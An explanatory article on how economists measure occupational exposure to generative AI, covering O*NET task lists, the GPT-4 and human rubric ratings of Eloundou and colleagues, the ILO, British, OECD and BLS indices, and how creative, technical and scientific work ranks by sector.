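# Which occupational tasks are most exposed to generative AI, sector by sector, and why creative, technical and scientific work often ranks high

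## What exposure means and how jobs are divided into tasks

Occupational exposure to artificial intelligence is an estimate of how much of the work in a job an AI system could speed up or help with. Economists have published such estimates since the 2010s, and many more have appeared since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces text, program code, images or sound on request. Researchers who measure exposure usually start from a list of the tasks in each occupation. They score each task for what AI could do with it, average the scores into a figure for the occupation, and often average again into a figure for an industry. Two careful rankings of the most exposed jobs or sectors can disagree because researchers handled one of these steps differently.

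### Why economists study tasks

A job consists of different tasks, and a machine seldom takes over all of them at once. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the example of cash machines, which took over many of a bank teller's functions even though they cannot verify a signature or chat politely while counting out change. Asking only whether a machine can do a teller's whole job would miss how cash machines affected tellers.

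Autor and colleagues looked at work from a machine's perspective, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Nonroutine tasks, such as driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque, are ones people can do without being able to state the rules. One job can contain both kinds, so a computer can replace part of a person's work while making the rest more valuable. Economists who studied wage inequality had earlier assumed that every technology simply makes labour or capital more productive. *Tasks at Work* (2026) points out that this assumption drove some of their conclusions. A model built from tasks allows different technologies to have different effects.

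### What O\*NET contains

Most exposure scores are based on one list of tasks, which comes from the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET). The US Department of Labor maintains this database as the successor to its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which Autor and colleagues used. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 tasks, each of which belongs to exactly one occupation.

For example, O\*NET OnLine's *Technical Writers* page lists 15 tasks for people who produce equipment manuals and similar documents. Some are writing or editing, such as developing online help documentation or editing what others have written. Technical writers also draw sketches, but much of the list consists of finding things out, such as by interviewing engineers, watching production to work out the operating procedure, and conferring with customers and plant executives about what a publication should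 cover.

Each task belongs to a single occupation, so O\*NET also has a hierarchy of work activities for comparing jobs. The top level has 41 broad activities, such as "Getting Information". O\*NET's *DWA Reference* file lists the 2,087 detailed work activities at the bottom level, such as "Write informational material", each of which covers several tasks. Some exposure researchers score tasks and others score activities, and the broader the unit, the more kinds of work share one score.

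The database also includes task ratings. The U.S. Department of Labor gathers data on about 200 occupations a year, mainly by sending questionnaires to workers at randomly sampled businesses. Where such workers are hard to reach, O\*NET's staff survey people with at least five years' experience of doing, teaching or supervising the job. Respondents state whether a task is relevant to their work, how important it is and how often they do it, choosing from seven frequency categories that run from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". A task counts as core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale, and as supplemental otherwise. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations.

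All this makes O\*NET far better than anything a researcher could assemble alone, but it has faults. *The O\*NET content model*, a review of the database, praises the sampling but criticizes gaps, duplication and vague wording. Some entries are also old. The task list for technical writers still includes "Arrange for typing, duplication, and distribution of material", which may count toward their exposure score. O\*NET describes jobs in the United States, and people with the same job title in another country may do quite different work.

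### What a score means

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), defines theoretical exposure as AI's potential to assist with or complete some of an occupation's work. The most influential scoring rule is stricter and counts a task only if AI could halve the time it takes at equal quality. BLS combined five earlier measures to sort occupations into four categories, from low to very high. It states explicitly that the categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, or estimates of how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers it will replace. Each exclusion reflects a real gap between what AI could do and what happens to people.

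Firms do not always adopt AI for the tasks exposed to it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), notes that a firm may leave an automatable task to its staff because wages are low and the new system is expensive. Regulation, ethics and the way a firm organises its work can have the same effect.

Suppose the firm does adopt AI. It may then let the system complete the task with little human input (automation) or give it to a worker who stays involved (augmentation), and the BLS categories do not separate the two. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, show with a small model why the difference matters. Output Y depends equally on technology A and human skill H:

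Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily technology and skill can substitute for each other. With 10 units of each, an office produces 10 reports. Suppose the technology becomes twice as effective while human hours stay the same. If technology and skill strongly complement each other (ρ = −1), output rises to about 13.3 reports, because the human hours limit the gain. If they substitute easily (ρ = 0.8), output rises to about 14.8, and the firm needs its analysts less. Both offices could have the same exposure score.

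Jobs do not necessarily disappear when machines can easily do their tasks. Productivity gains lower prices, and if customers respond by buying much more, an occupation can grow while machines do more of its work. Occupations with low exposure can also lose jobs. The ILO observes that nobody built a robot to repair typewriters, but typewriter mechanics lost their work when offices switched to word processors.

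Pay depends on which tasks AI takes. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a technology handles the less expert part of a job, demand for specialists can grow and wages can rise. When it lets more people do the expert part, more of them qualify for the job and wages can fall. An average over all tasks cannot distinguish these cases.

BLS warns that its categories are relative, so "high" means high compared with other occupations. It also cautions that the theoretical measures behind the scores are based on AI as it stood no later than mid-2023, more than three years ago, and that most of the sources leave out image and video generation, which matters for creative work. All five sources also treat an occupation as a set of independent pieces. A technical writer who can draft a manual in an hour may still have to wait a week to interview the engineer,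 in which case the manual will come out no sooner.

### From tasks to occupations to sectors

An occupation's score is an average of its tasks' scores, ideally weighted by the time workers spend on each task. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, write this as A = Σ πₖaₖ, where aₖ is the score of task k and πₖ is its share of the work, with the shares adding up to one.

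O\*NET doesn't provide the share of time workers spend on each task, because its questionnaires cover how often workers do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi convert the frequency categories into yearly counts, such as 260 for "Daily" and 2,080 for "Hourly or more", and assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long each time. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to rare but lengthy "deep work".

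A hypothetical occupation with two tasks shows how large the error could be. Workers answer queries 780 times a year, at ten minutes each, and write a long document 24 times a year, at forty hours each. Writing takes up 88% of their hours but only 3% of their task occurrences. If AI can speed up the writing but not the queries, the occupation scores 0.88 when weighted by time and 0.03 when weighted by frequency. Real occupations have more tasks (the median is 19) and would seldom be so lopsided. But on Bouquet and Sheffi's weights, the top three tasks still make up about 31% of the work on average, so a mistake about one of them can shift the occupation's score.

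Many researchers count all tasks equally, or give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, rather than weighting tasks by how long they take. The choice between these schemes often makes little difference. When Steele and Cruz recomputed one older measure with and without weights for importance, the two sets of occupation scores had a correlation of 0.986. Neither version accounts for task length, though, so the correlation can't show whether task length matters.

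Going from occupations to sectors is simpler. A sector's score is the average of the scores of the occupations in it, weighted by how many people each employs. Take a sector where 40% of workers are in occupations that score 0.6 and 60% are in occupations that score 0.2:

(0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36

No worker in this sector has a score of 0.36. The figure can also change when AI's abilities don't. It rises to 0.44 if the sector hires until 60% of its workers are in the high-scoring occupations. Weighting by pay instead of headcount raises the original sector's score to about 0.43 if people in the high-scoring occupations earn twice as much as the others. Pay weighting has a similar effect across the US economy, where Bouquet and Sheffi found that tasks exposed to software built on large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) account for about 42% of employment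 but 52% of the wage bill.

Occupation groups differ from sectors, although journalists and even researchers mix them up. The US classification sorts occupations into 22 broad groups by the kind of work people do, whereas a sector is defined by what the employer produces. A software developer at a bank belongs to the computer and mathematical group but works in the finance sector. Despite the similar names, the "business and financial operations" group includes accountants in hospitals and factories, while the finance sector includes tellers, receptionists and security guards.

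The ILO reports that business and financial operations and computer and mathematical occupations are among the most exposed groups when researchers average several measures. Banks and software companies may not top a ranking of sectors, though, because their exposure also depends on who else they employ. Occupational groups also combine very different jobs. The group most people would call "creative" is arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, which includes technical writers and graphic designers but also dancers and professional athletes. Because its average includes people whose work text generators don't affect, the group can have a middling score even if writers score high.

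### Measures before 2023

Twenty years ago economists expected technology to affect quite different work. Autor and colleagues argued in 2003 that computers would replace people in routine tasks such as record-keeping and calculation, and would help them in nonroutine ones. They predicted "strong complementarities" in legal writing and in forming and testing hypotheses. They tied these predictions to the technology of the day, and mentioned neural networks, the kind of software on which today's language models run, as still under development. In 2017, Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether 70 occupations were automatable and trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702, using nine O\*NET variables for things they thought machines would find hard, including originality and persuasion. The occupations they rated most exposed tended to be badly paid, and the ILO's comparison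 found a correlation of −0.56 between their scores and wages.

Other researchers tried to tie exposure more closely to AI. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had online workers rate 2,069 detailed work activities against 23 criteria for machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. Webb (2020) took verb–noun pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions, a method that favours the kinds of invention companies patent. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) asked about 2,000 people how far ten AI applications, including reading comprehension and image recognition, related to 52 human abilities. The correlation between exposure and wages was −0.07 for the first of these measures, 0.27 for Webb's and 0.54 for the one based on abilities. Some researchers were therefore finding well before ChatGPT that AI was most relevant to well-paid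 desk work. After its release, researchers began to assess directly what a language model could do with each task, and writing, analysis and programming, which Frey and Osborne's generation had thought fairly safe, moved towards the top of the rankings. In 2023 Felten and colleagues scored exposure to image generation separately, and the highest-scoring occupations included interior designers, architects and art directors.

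## Rating tasks against a written rubric

The most influential of these direct assessments is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by four researchers, three of them affiliated with OpenAI. They wrote rules for deciding whether a language model could speed up a task, and had both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 apply them to the O\*NET task list. The title refers to both generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, and general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, that spread through a whole economy. The first version appeared in March 2023, and *Science* published a shorter one in 2024.

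The scores date from early 2023, and researchers still use them in late 2026. They are the main measure of exposure in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) and in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions. The AI company Cohere says in a 2026 post, *The future of work debate has an evidence problem*, that the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the European Parliament have all cited the paper and that proposals in the US Senate refer to it. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace this spread in *AI Exposure Scores* and warn that people who reuse the numbers often leave out the limitations that came with them.

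### The question and the four labels

Raters imagine a worker of average expertise who has OpenAI's most powerful language model, a laptop with the usual tools, and any software or computer hardware that the task description mentions, but no other physical equipment. The model takes in and returns text, can handle about 2,000 words of background, and has no information about the past year unless the worker supplies it. They then decide whether this worker could finish the task in half the time or less at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the output would not notice or care that a model had helped.

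Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They wanted a number that raters could interpret easily, and they set it high because they expected real time savings to fall short of their estimates. In their own trial labelling, a task passed roughly when the model could do the core of the work or nearly all of it. A yes-or-no threshold loses a lot of information, because a task that AI shortens by 40% scores zero, while one it shortens by half scores the same as one it finishes almost unaided.

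Each task gets one of four labels.

| Label | When raters use it | Examples in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human contact | In-person demonstrations |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, can halve the time | Writing or editing text and code, translating, summarising medium-length documents |
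| E2, tool-dependent exposure | The model alone may not be enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time | Summarising longer documents, looking up current facts online, searching an organisation's files |
| E3, exposure given image capabilities | The time falls significantly if the worker also has a system that can view and create images | Reading text from PDFs, creating or editing digital images |

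The E3 category exists only to make labelling easier. Eloundou and colleagues merge it with E2 in every analysis, so producing a picture always counts as tool-dependent exposure, while writing a paragraph usually counts as direct exposure.

The line between E1 and E2 also reflects the products of early 2023, when the basic chatbot couldn't look anything up online. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rewrote the rubric for 2026 and added web browsing to the standalone system's abilities. Some tasks that needed extra software under the old rules presumably no longer do.

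### Scientific, technical and creative tasks under the rubric

Eloundou and colleagues gave raters a few labelled examples with explanations, which show how they meant the rules to work. One is an O\*NET task for computer and information research scientists: "Apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology". They labelled it E1, explaining that a model can learn theoretical expertise in training and that a worker can include the principles to be adapted in the text input.

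This is a generous reading. It shows that the knowledge and the input can take the form of text, which falls far short of showing that a scientist would invent something in half the time. The task description is also so broad that it's hard to say what the finished output would be, or how anyone would check that its quality was equal. A rater who followed this example would probably give E1 to many other research tasks.

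The rubric gives a more cautious label, E2, to a medical task: allergists and immunologists prescribing medication such as antihistamines and antibiotics. According to the explanation, the model can guess at diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes, but a person still has to use judgement and make the final decision. By definition, an E2 task should need additional software, but this one needs a human to take responsibility, and it's unclear what program could do that. So E2 contains at least two kinds of task, those that need a better tool and those that a professional would have to approve however good the tool became.

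Technical tasks vary in their exposure. Writing code from complex instructions is a listed E1 activity, so much of a programmer's work qualifies as E1. The labelled example from a technical trade is for inspectors and testers, who "adjust, clean, or repair products or processing equipment" when they find defects. This task is E0 because more than half of it must be done by hand.

None of the rubric's labelled O\*NET tasks comes from a creative occupation, so those cases depend on two general clauses, under which writing text is E1 and creating or editing digital images is E3. If a lyricist and an illustrator could each get a usable draft from an AI system within a minute, the lyricist's task would count in full, while the illustrator's would count half in the most widely used measure. The human raters put poets, lyricists and creative writers among the most directly exposed occupations, with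 68.8% of their tasks at E1. Graphic designers are instead listed among the occupations whose scores varied most.

### People and GPT-4 as raters

The human ratings mostly cover O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, plus some individual tasks. Eloundou and her three colleagues labelled the activities that clearly need physical effort or dexterity, and contractors who had previously reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest. The contractors knew the technology well, but the researchers concede that they came from a narrow range of occupations and may have misjudged unfamiliar jobs. The contractors also mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both an online merchant who e-mails order confirmations and a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter. The researchers collected extra labels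 for the tasks where disagreement was large.

GPT-4 rated all 19,265 pairs of tasks and occupations that O\*NET then listed. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted the wording of its rubric to bring its ratings closer to a set of human labels, so some of the agreement between people and the model results from that adjustment.

People and GPT-4 agreed 82.1% of the time on whether a task is exposed at all. Each called about half of all tasks exposed, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task is directly exposed (E1), but this is much closer to chance because the label is rare. People gave it to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, and two raters assigning it at random at those rates would agree on 75% of tasks. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.223 for E1, compared with 0.654 for exposure of either kind. These figures imply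 that people agreed with only about a third of GPT-4's E1 labels.

GPT-4's ratings weren't fully consistent either. Given two slightly different wordings of the rubric, it gave the same answer about direct exposure for 91.1% of tasks, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.611.

Averages hide most of the disagreement between human raters and GPT-4. For the typical occupation, both rated 14% of tasks as directly exposed, but they often chose different tasks. The scores are therefore more reliable for the economy as a whole than for any single task. They are also more reliable on whether AI could help with a task than on whether a chatbot alone would be enough.

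Eloundou and colleagues found that raters tended to have trouble rating three kinds of task. In meetings and negotiations, several people would have to change their habits before AI could save any time. In counselling or decision-making, rules or norms call for a human. Other tasks, such as making restaurant reservations, already have a good tool, so it was unclear what a language model would add.

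They say that neither set of ratings is the ground truth, and they present the human ratings as their main result. Later researchers have often preferred GPT-4's. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* uses GPT-4's ratings and leaves out the human ones, and Mouchel and colleagues take GPT-4's task ratings as their benchmark. Much of what people now call the 2023 scores therefore consists of an early GPT-4's ratings of what language models could do. The results depend heavily on the rater. Lund and colleagues report that when other researchers repeated the exercise with three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

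### Alpha, beta and zeta

To turn labels into a score for an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues had to decide how much a tool-dependent task should count. They calculated three scores, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label (and E2 includes E3):

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

An occupation with five equally weighted tasks, two rated E1, two E2 and one E0, has an alpha of 2/5 = 0.4, a beta of (2 + 0.5 × 2)/5 = 0.6 and a zeta of 4/5 = 0.8. Alpha is the lower bound, based on what a chatbot could do alone, and zeta is the upper bound, based on what it could do if someone built all the software that raters could imagine.

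Beta, the score most people cite, is always halfway between alpha and zeta, so occupations with the same beta can differ widely. An occupation with three E1 tasks and two E0 tasks also has a beta of 0.6, but its alpha and zeta are 0.6 as well. Its workers could get the whole benefit from a chatbot subscription, whereas workers in the first occupation would have to wait for someone to build, sell and install more tools to get all of theirs.

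Eloundou and colleagues chose the half weight to allow for that extra investment and did not estimate it from data. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data could determine the weight, because it is a judgment about how much credit to give today for software that may not exist yet.

### How much work is exposed

The share of tasks counted as exposed depends heavily on the score used. About 15% of all tasks are directly exposed. Including tool-dependent tasks raises the share to 47% by the human ratings and 56% by GPT-4's.

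The most quoted figures are that about 80% of workers are in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, and about 19% are in occupations where at least half are. Both use beta. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed with the chatbot alone, and up to 49% do with all the imagined software. The *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* leads with a similar pair of figures, 1.8% of jobs and just over 46%. Quoting only one figure from either pair leaves out most of the uncertainty.

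Eloundou and colleagues write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if tasks don't represent how people do most of the work in an occupation.

The top occupations also change with the score and the rater. This table combines the top five that Eloundou and colleagues list for alpha and for beta, with the percentage of tasks exposed. A dash means the occupation is not in the top five for that score.

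| Rated by | Occupation | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Interpreters and translators | 76.5 | 82.4 |
| People | Survey researchers | 75.0 | 84.4 |
| People | Poets, lyricists and creative writers | 68.8 | – |
| People | Public relations specialists | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| People | Animal scientists | 66.7 | 77.8 |
| People | Writers and authors | – | 82.5 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematicians | 100 | 100 |
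| GPT-4 | Correspondence clerks | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4 | Blockchain engineers | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4 | Court reporters and simultaneous captioners | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4 | Proofreaders and copy markers | 90.9 | 95.5 |

Based on the human ratings, 15 occupations have a zeta score of 100%, including mathematicians, tax preparers and web designers. Based on GPT-4's ratings, 86 do, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries.

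The lists include creative, technical and scientific jobs, which supports the usual claim that such work is highly exposed, but they also include clerks, proofreaders, tax preparers and legal secretaries. No occupation appears on both alpha lists or on both beta lists.

GPT-4 and the human raters could differ widely, as they did on mathematicians. GPT-4 judged that a chatbot alone could halve the time for every one of a mathematician's tasks. The human raters also considered all of those tasks exposed, but they must have thought that at least a third needed further software, because mathematicians are not on their list of the highest alpha scores, whose lowest entry is 66.7%. The human view seems more believable for a model available in early 2023.

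At the other end, neither people nor GPT-4 found a single exposed task in 34 occupations, among them dishwashers, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and athletes.

*Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), reproduces a passage from the *Science* article that describes exposure by type of work rather than job title. According to the passage, exposure is common in occupations that produce written text or code and in those that involve routine information processing. The second group includes much clerical work, which people tend to overlook when they cite the article for its findings on poets and programmers.

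### Wages and preparation

Better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, with many exceptions in both directions. Knowledge at Wharton reported that this surprised Daniel Rock, one of the four researchers, because people had usually expected automation to reach lower-paid work first.

Exposure rises with the preparation a job requires, then dips at the highest level. O\*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by how much education, experience and training they need. By the human ratings, average beta is 0.06 in the first zone, which includes dishwashers, 0.16 in the second, 0.26 in the third and 0.47 in the fourth, where a bachelor's degree is typical and the examples include database administrators and graphic designers. It slips to 0.43 in the fifth zone, which includes lawyers, pharmacists and astronomers. The share of workers in occupations with a beta above 0.5 falls more clearly,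 from 34.5% in the fourth zone to 26.5% in the fifth. Many research jobs require the long training typical of the fifth zone, so this is a first small reason to doubt that the most scientific work is the most exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues also compared their scores with earlier measures in a single regression. Higher exposure to language models was associated with higher scores on Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure of suitability for machine learning, and with lower scores for exposure to robots, for routine manual work and, in the main ratings, for Frey and Osborne's probability of automation. Together, the earlier measures and wages explained 60 to 72% of the variation in the new scores, and the rest was either new information or noise in the ratings.

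Two months after the first version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) released a close variant, *Generative AI and Firm Values*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, the same 19,265 tasks and nearly the same labels from E0 to E3, along with two sample exchanges showing good answers. Exposure was highest in occupations heavy in nonroutine analytical work or routine desk work, lowest in manual occupations, and in between for work with other people. Higher-paid occupations were again more exposed. This only weakly confirms the first result, because the study borrowed the rubric and used a model from the same company, but it suggests that the broad pattern doesn't depend on GPT-4's particular judgements.

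Eisfeldt and colleagues added an exposure score for companies. They used millions of public employee profiles to work out which occupations each listed US company employed, then averaged the exposure of its staff. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, shares in the most exposed companies earned over 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed. Investors evidently thought the technology mattered to those companies, but the returns don't show whether they expected it to help the staff or replace them, and Eisfeldt and colleagues take no position on that.

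### Exposure and skills

O\*NET also rates how important various skills are to each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues ran a regression of the human exposure ratings on ten basic skills and programming, with each skill's importance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A coefficient of 0.6 therefore means that an occupation where the skill matters most scores 0.6 higher than one where it matters least, if the two are alike in all the other skills. These are the four results that bear most directly on creative, technical and scientific work:

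| Skill | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.637 | +0.623 | +0.609 |
| Writing | +0.368 | +0.467 | +0.566 |
| Science | −0.114 | −0.230 | −0.346 |
| Critical thinking | −0.264 | −0.196 | −0.129 |

Programming and writing skills go with much higher exposure on all three scores, as is usually claimed. Science and critical thinking skills go with lower exposure on all three. For science, this negative link gets stronger as the scores include more imagined software, though one would expect it to weaken if scientists were only waiting for better tools.

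Yet scientists do rank high when researchers group occupations. Tech Brew (2024), a technology newsletter, reported from the *Science* article that the most exposed cluster of jobs was "scientists and researchers", ahead of "technologists" such as software engineers and data scientists. (It described this as a risk of future job loss, which the scores do not measure.)

The two findings are compatible because the regression compares occupations that are alike in every other skill, whereas real scientists also read, write and program a great deal. If two occupations differ only in that science is 0.5 more important in one, that occupation's predicted beta is about 0.12 lower (0.5 × 0.230). If programming is also 0.5 more important there, that adds about 0.31 (0.5 × 0.623), so its predicted beta is 0.20 higher overall. On this evidence, scientific jobs score high because they involve a lot of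 text and code, even though science skills themselves are associated with lower scores.

Eloundou and colleagues conclude from the negative coefficients on science and critical thinking that occupations requiring these skills are less likely to be affected by current models. That conclusion is stronger than the regression supports, because skills overlap heavily. A job that needs a lot of critical thinking nearly always needs a lot of reading, and reading comprehension has a positive coefficient (+0.470 on beta). When a regression estimates separate effects for skills that rise and fall together, a negative coefficient on one of them may be a poor guide to how exposed the jobs that require it are.

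They don't explain the negative sign on science. One likely reason is that O\*NET's science skill, defined as using scientific rules and methods to solve problems, matters in hospitals and laboratories as well as in offices. Much of the work in hospitals and laboratories consists of examining patients or handling samples and equipment, most of which is E0 under the rubric.

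## Exposure scores sector by sector

Computer and mathematical occupations score far above every other group on the 2023 rubric, with an average of 0.741. Office and administrative support is second at 0.602, and business and financial operations third at 0.524. Arts, design and media occupations rank sixth of the 22 groups, and scientific occupations ninth, just behind sales. Frank and colleagues calculated these averages for their study of unemployment. The top scores in their list match GPT-4's beta ratings rather than the human ones, so the ranking reflects GPT-4's ratings. The averages also weight every occupation in a group equally, so blockchain engineers count as much as software developers.

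Researchers who start from other task lists, or ask a different question about each task, get a different order.

### Language and image generators in 2023

The measure that Felten, Raj and Seamans based on human abilities adds up how closely AI applications relate to each ability, with more weight on the abilities that O\*NET lists as important in the job. In 2023 the three researchers limited the sum to one application at a time, which gave separate rankings for language modelling and image generation. Seamans (2024), in *Occupational Exposure to AI*, also ranks industries, and these are the top five for each:

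| Rank | Language modelling | Image generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal services | Architectural and engineering services |
| 2 | Securities and other financial investments | Specialised design services |
| 3 | Insurance agencies and brokerages | Accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll |
| 4 | Insurance and employee benefit funds | Scientific research and development services |
| 5 | Lenders that don't take deposits | Software publishers |

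Architecture, specialised design and scientific research are not among the 20 industries most exposed to language models. Telemarketers are the most exposed occupation, and 14 of the top 20 occupations are university teachers of subjects such as English, history and law.

Some of the image rankings are hard to believe. Accounting firms rank third among industries and air traffic controllers fifteenth among occupations, though neither has much use for generated pictures. This method gives similar scores to jobs that draw on the same abilities, whether or not the tool could produce anything those jobs need. The rankings are best read as a record of 2023, when people still thought of text and image generators as separate products.

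### The ILO index of 2025

The ILO's global index estimates how far AI could automate each task. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, began with a Polish list of 29,753 tasks instead of O\*NET. They asked 1,640 people working in Poland to rate tasks in their own broad field from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full automation), and got ratings for 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed a sample of these, and the team used language models to reconcile the two sets of scores. They then gave a model the reconciled scores as examples and had it rate the 3,265 tasks in the international classification of occupations.

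Each occupation has a mean score between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation, which measures how much its tasks' scores vary. Gmyrek and colleagues use both to sort occupations into four "gradients" of exposure. An occupation is in Gradient 4, the highest, if its mean is at least 0.6 and the mean minus one standard deviation is at least 0.5, so most of its tasks must score high. The other three gradients require only that the mean plus one standard deviation reach 0.5. Gradient 3 covers means from 0.5 to 0.6, Gradient 2 covers means from 0.4 to 0.5, and Gradient 1 covers means below 0.4.

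Near the bottom, this rule can place an occupation with a lower mean above one with a higher mean. Taxi and van drivers have a mean of 0.28 but are in Gradient 1 because their task scores vary widely (0.28 + 0.23 = 0.51). Lawyers have a mean of 0.36 but fall outside all four gradients because their task scores vary less (0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45). The means are therefore a better guide to the ranking than the gradient labels.

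Clerical work is the most exposed. Data entry clerks have the highest score of any occupation, 0.70, followed by typists at 0.65 and bookkeeping clerks at 0.64. Eight of the 13 occupations in Gradient 4 are clerical, and the others are securities dealers, financial analysts, loan officers, call-centre salespeople, and web and multimedia developers. About a quarter of the world's workers are in one of the four gradients, and 3.3% are in Gradient 4. In high-income countries, 9.6% of employed women are in Gradient 4, compared with 3.5% of employed men, because women hold more of the clerical jobs.

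The scores also changed between the ILO's first index in 2023 and this one. Clerical scores fell because the first index had rated tasks such as taking meeting notes or scheduling appointments as high as 0.9, but two years of experience showed that they still took considerable human effort. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists, and several financial and software jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues attribute these increases to models that had become able to handle images, audio and video and to carry out some multi-step tasks alone.

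### The British, OECD and American measures

Britain's Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI) uses the rubric's four labels but sets a lower threshold for exposure. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, count a task as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by 25% compared with the tools people already use. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rate 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or persuading others, separately for each of 25 broad occupation groups. The model gave a probability for each label instead of choosing one, so a task with a 40% chance of direct exposure and a 20% chance of tool-dependent exposure scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

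The weights come from a national survey in which workers said how important each activity was in their own job, so two people with the same job title can have different scores. A job made up of an essential task (score 0.5, weight 1) and a "not very important" one (score 0.1, weight 0.25) would score (0.5 + 0.025) / 1.25 = 0.42.

The average British job has an exposure score of 0.40. About 94% of jobs have some exposure, but only 13% score above 0.5. Henseke and colleagues estimate that, if the scores are read literally, workers in the average job could save 6 to 13% of their working time, depending on how much additional software firms install. The highest-scoring occupations are information technology and telecommunications professionals (0.518), research and development managers (0.517), and conservation and environment professionals (0.515).

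This is the strongest result for scientific and technical work in any of the indices, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. All three occupations belong to the same broad group (science, research, engineering and technology professionals), one of 25. Gemini rated tasks for that group as a whole, so all three have identical task ratings, which can't distinguish a conservation officer from a software engineer. The tiny differences between their scores come entirely from the importance ratings.

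*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) scores occupations rather than individual tasks. It compares what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation demands, and calls the difference the AI Capability Gap. A smaller gap means higher exposure. The gap is smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and other tasks that can be reduced to explicit rules. It is largest for work that needs judgement in context, an understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility. The index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026). Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support is the closest match to current AI.

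Three of the five sources behind the BLS categories are theoretical: the 2021 measure by Felten and colleagues, the rubric scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and the variant by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two map real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to work tasks. For each source, BLS replaced an occupation's score with its percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It then took the median of each occupation's theoretical ranks and the median of its usage ranks, and used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into four categories based on those two numbers.

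Suppose an occupation ranks at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 on the three theoretical measures, and at 0.70 and 0.30 on the two measures of use. Its medians are 0.90 and 0.50. The 0.40 could be any value up to 0.90 without changing the theoretical median. Two of the three theoretical sources share a rubric, so they will often agree, and the measure based on abilities will then make little difference. "Very high" generally means that AI could help with a larger share of the job's tasks than in other occupations, and that people have been observed using it for some of them. High theoretical scores alone may therefore not be enough to reach the top category.

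### The rankings side by side

The table below compares the group averages on the 2023 rubric with the ILO index. Because the ILO classifies occupations differently, its column gives the lowest and highest scores among the occupations that most closely match each American group. The last column lists notable rankings from other studies, including EY's *The impact of GenAI on the labor market*, which applies Webb's patent-based measure.

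| Occupation group | 2023 rubric | ILO index | Position in other rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.741 | 0.49–0.60 | GAISI: IT professionals first; patents: among the highest |
| Office and administrative | 0.602 | 0.37–0.70 | OECD: closest match to AI; patents: administrative assistants near the bottom |
| Business and financial | 0.524 | 0.39–0.62 | – |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.491 | 0.29–0.48 | Image generation: architects second; patents: among the highest |
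| Legal | 0.485 | 0.31–0.39 | Language models: judges in the top 20; patents: among the highest |
| Arts, design and media | 0.471 | 0.13–0.59 | Image generation: interior designers first |
| Management | 0.463 | 0.22–0.47 | GAISI: research and development managers second |
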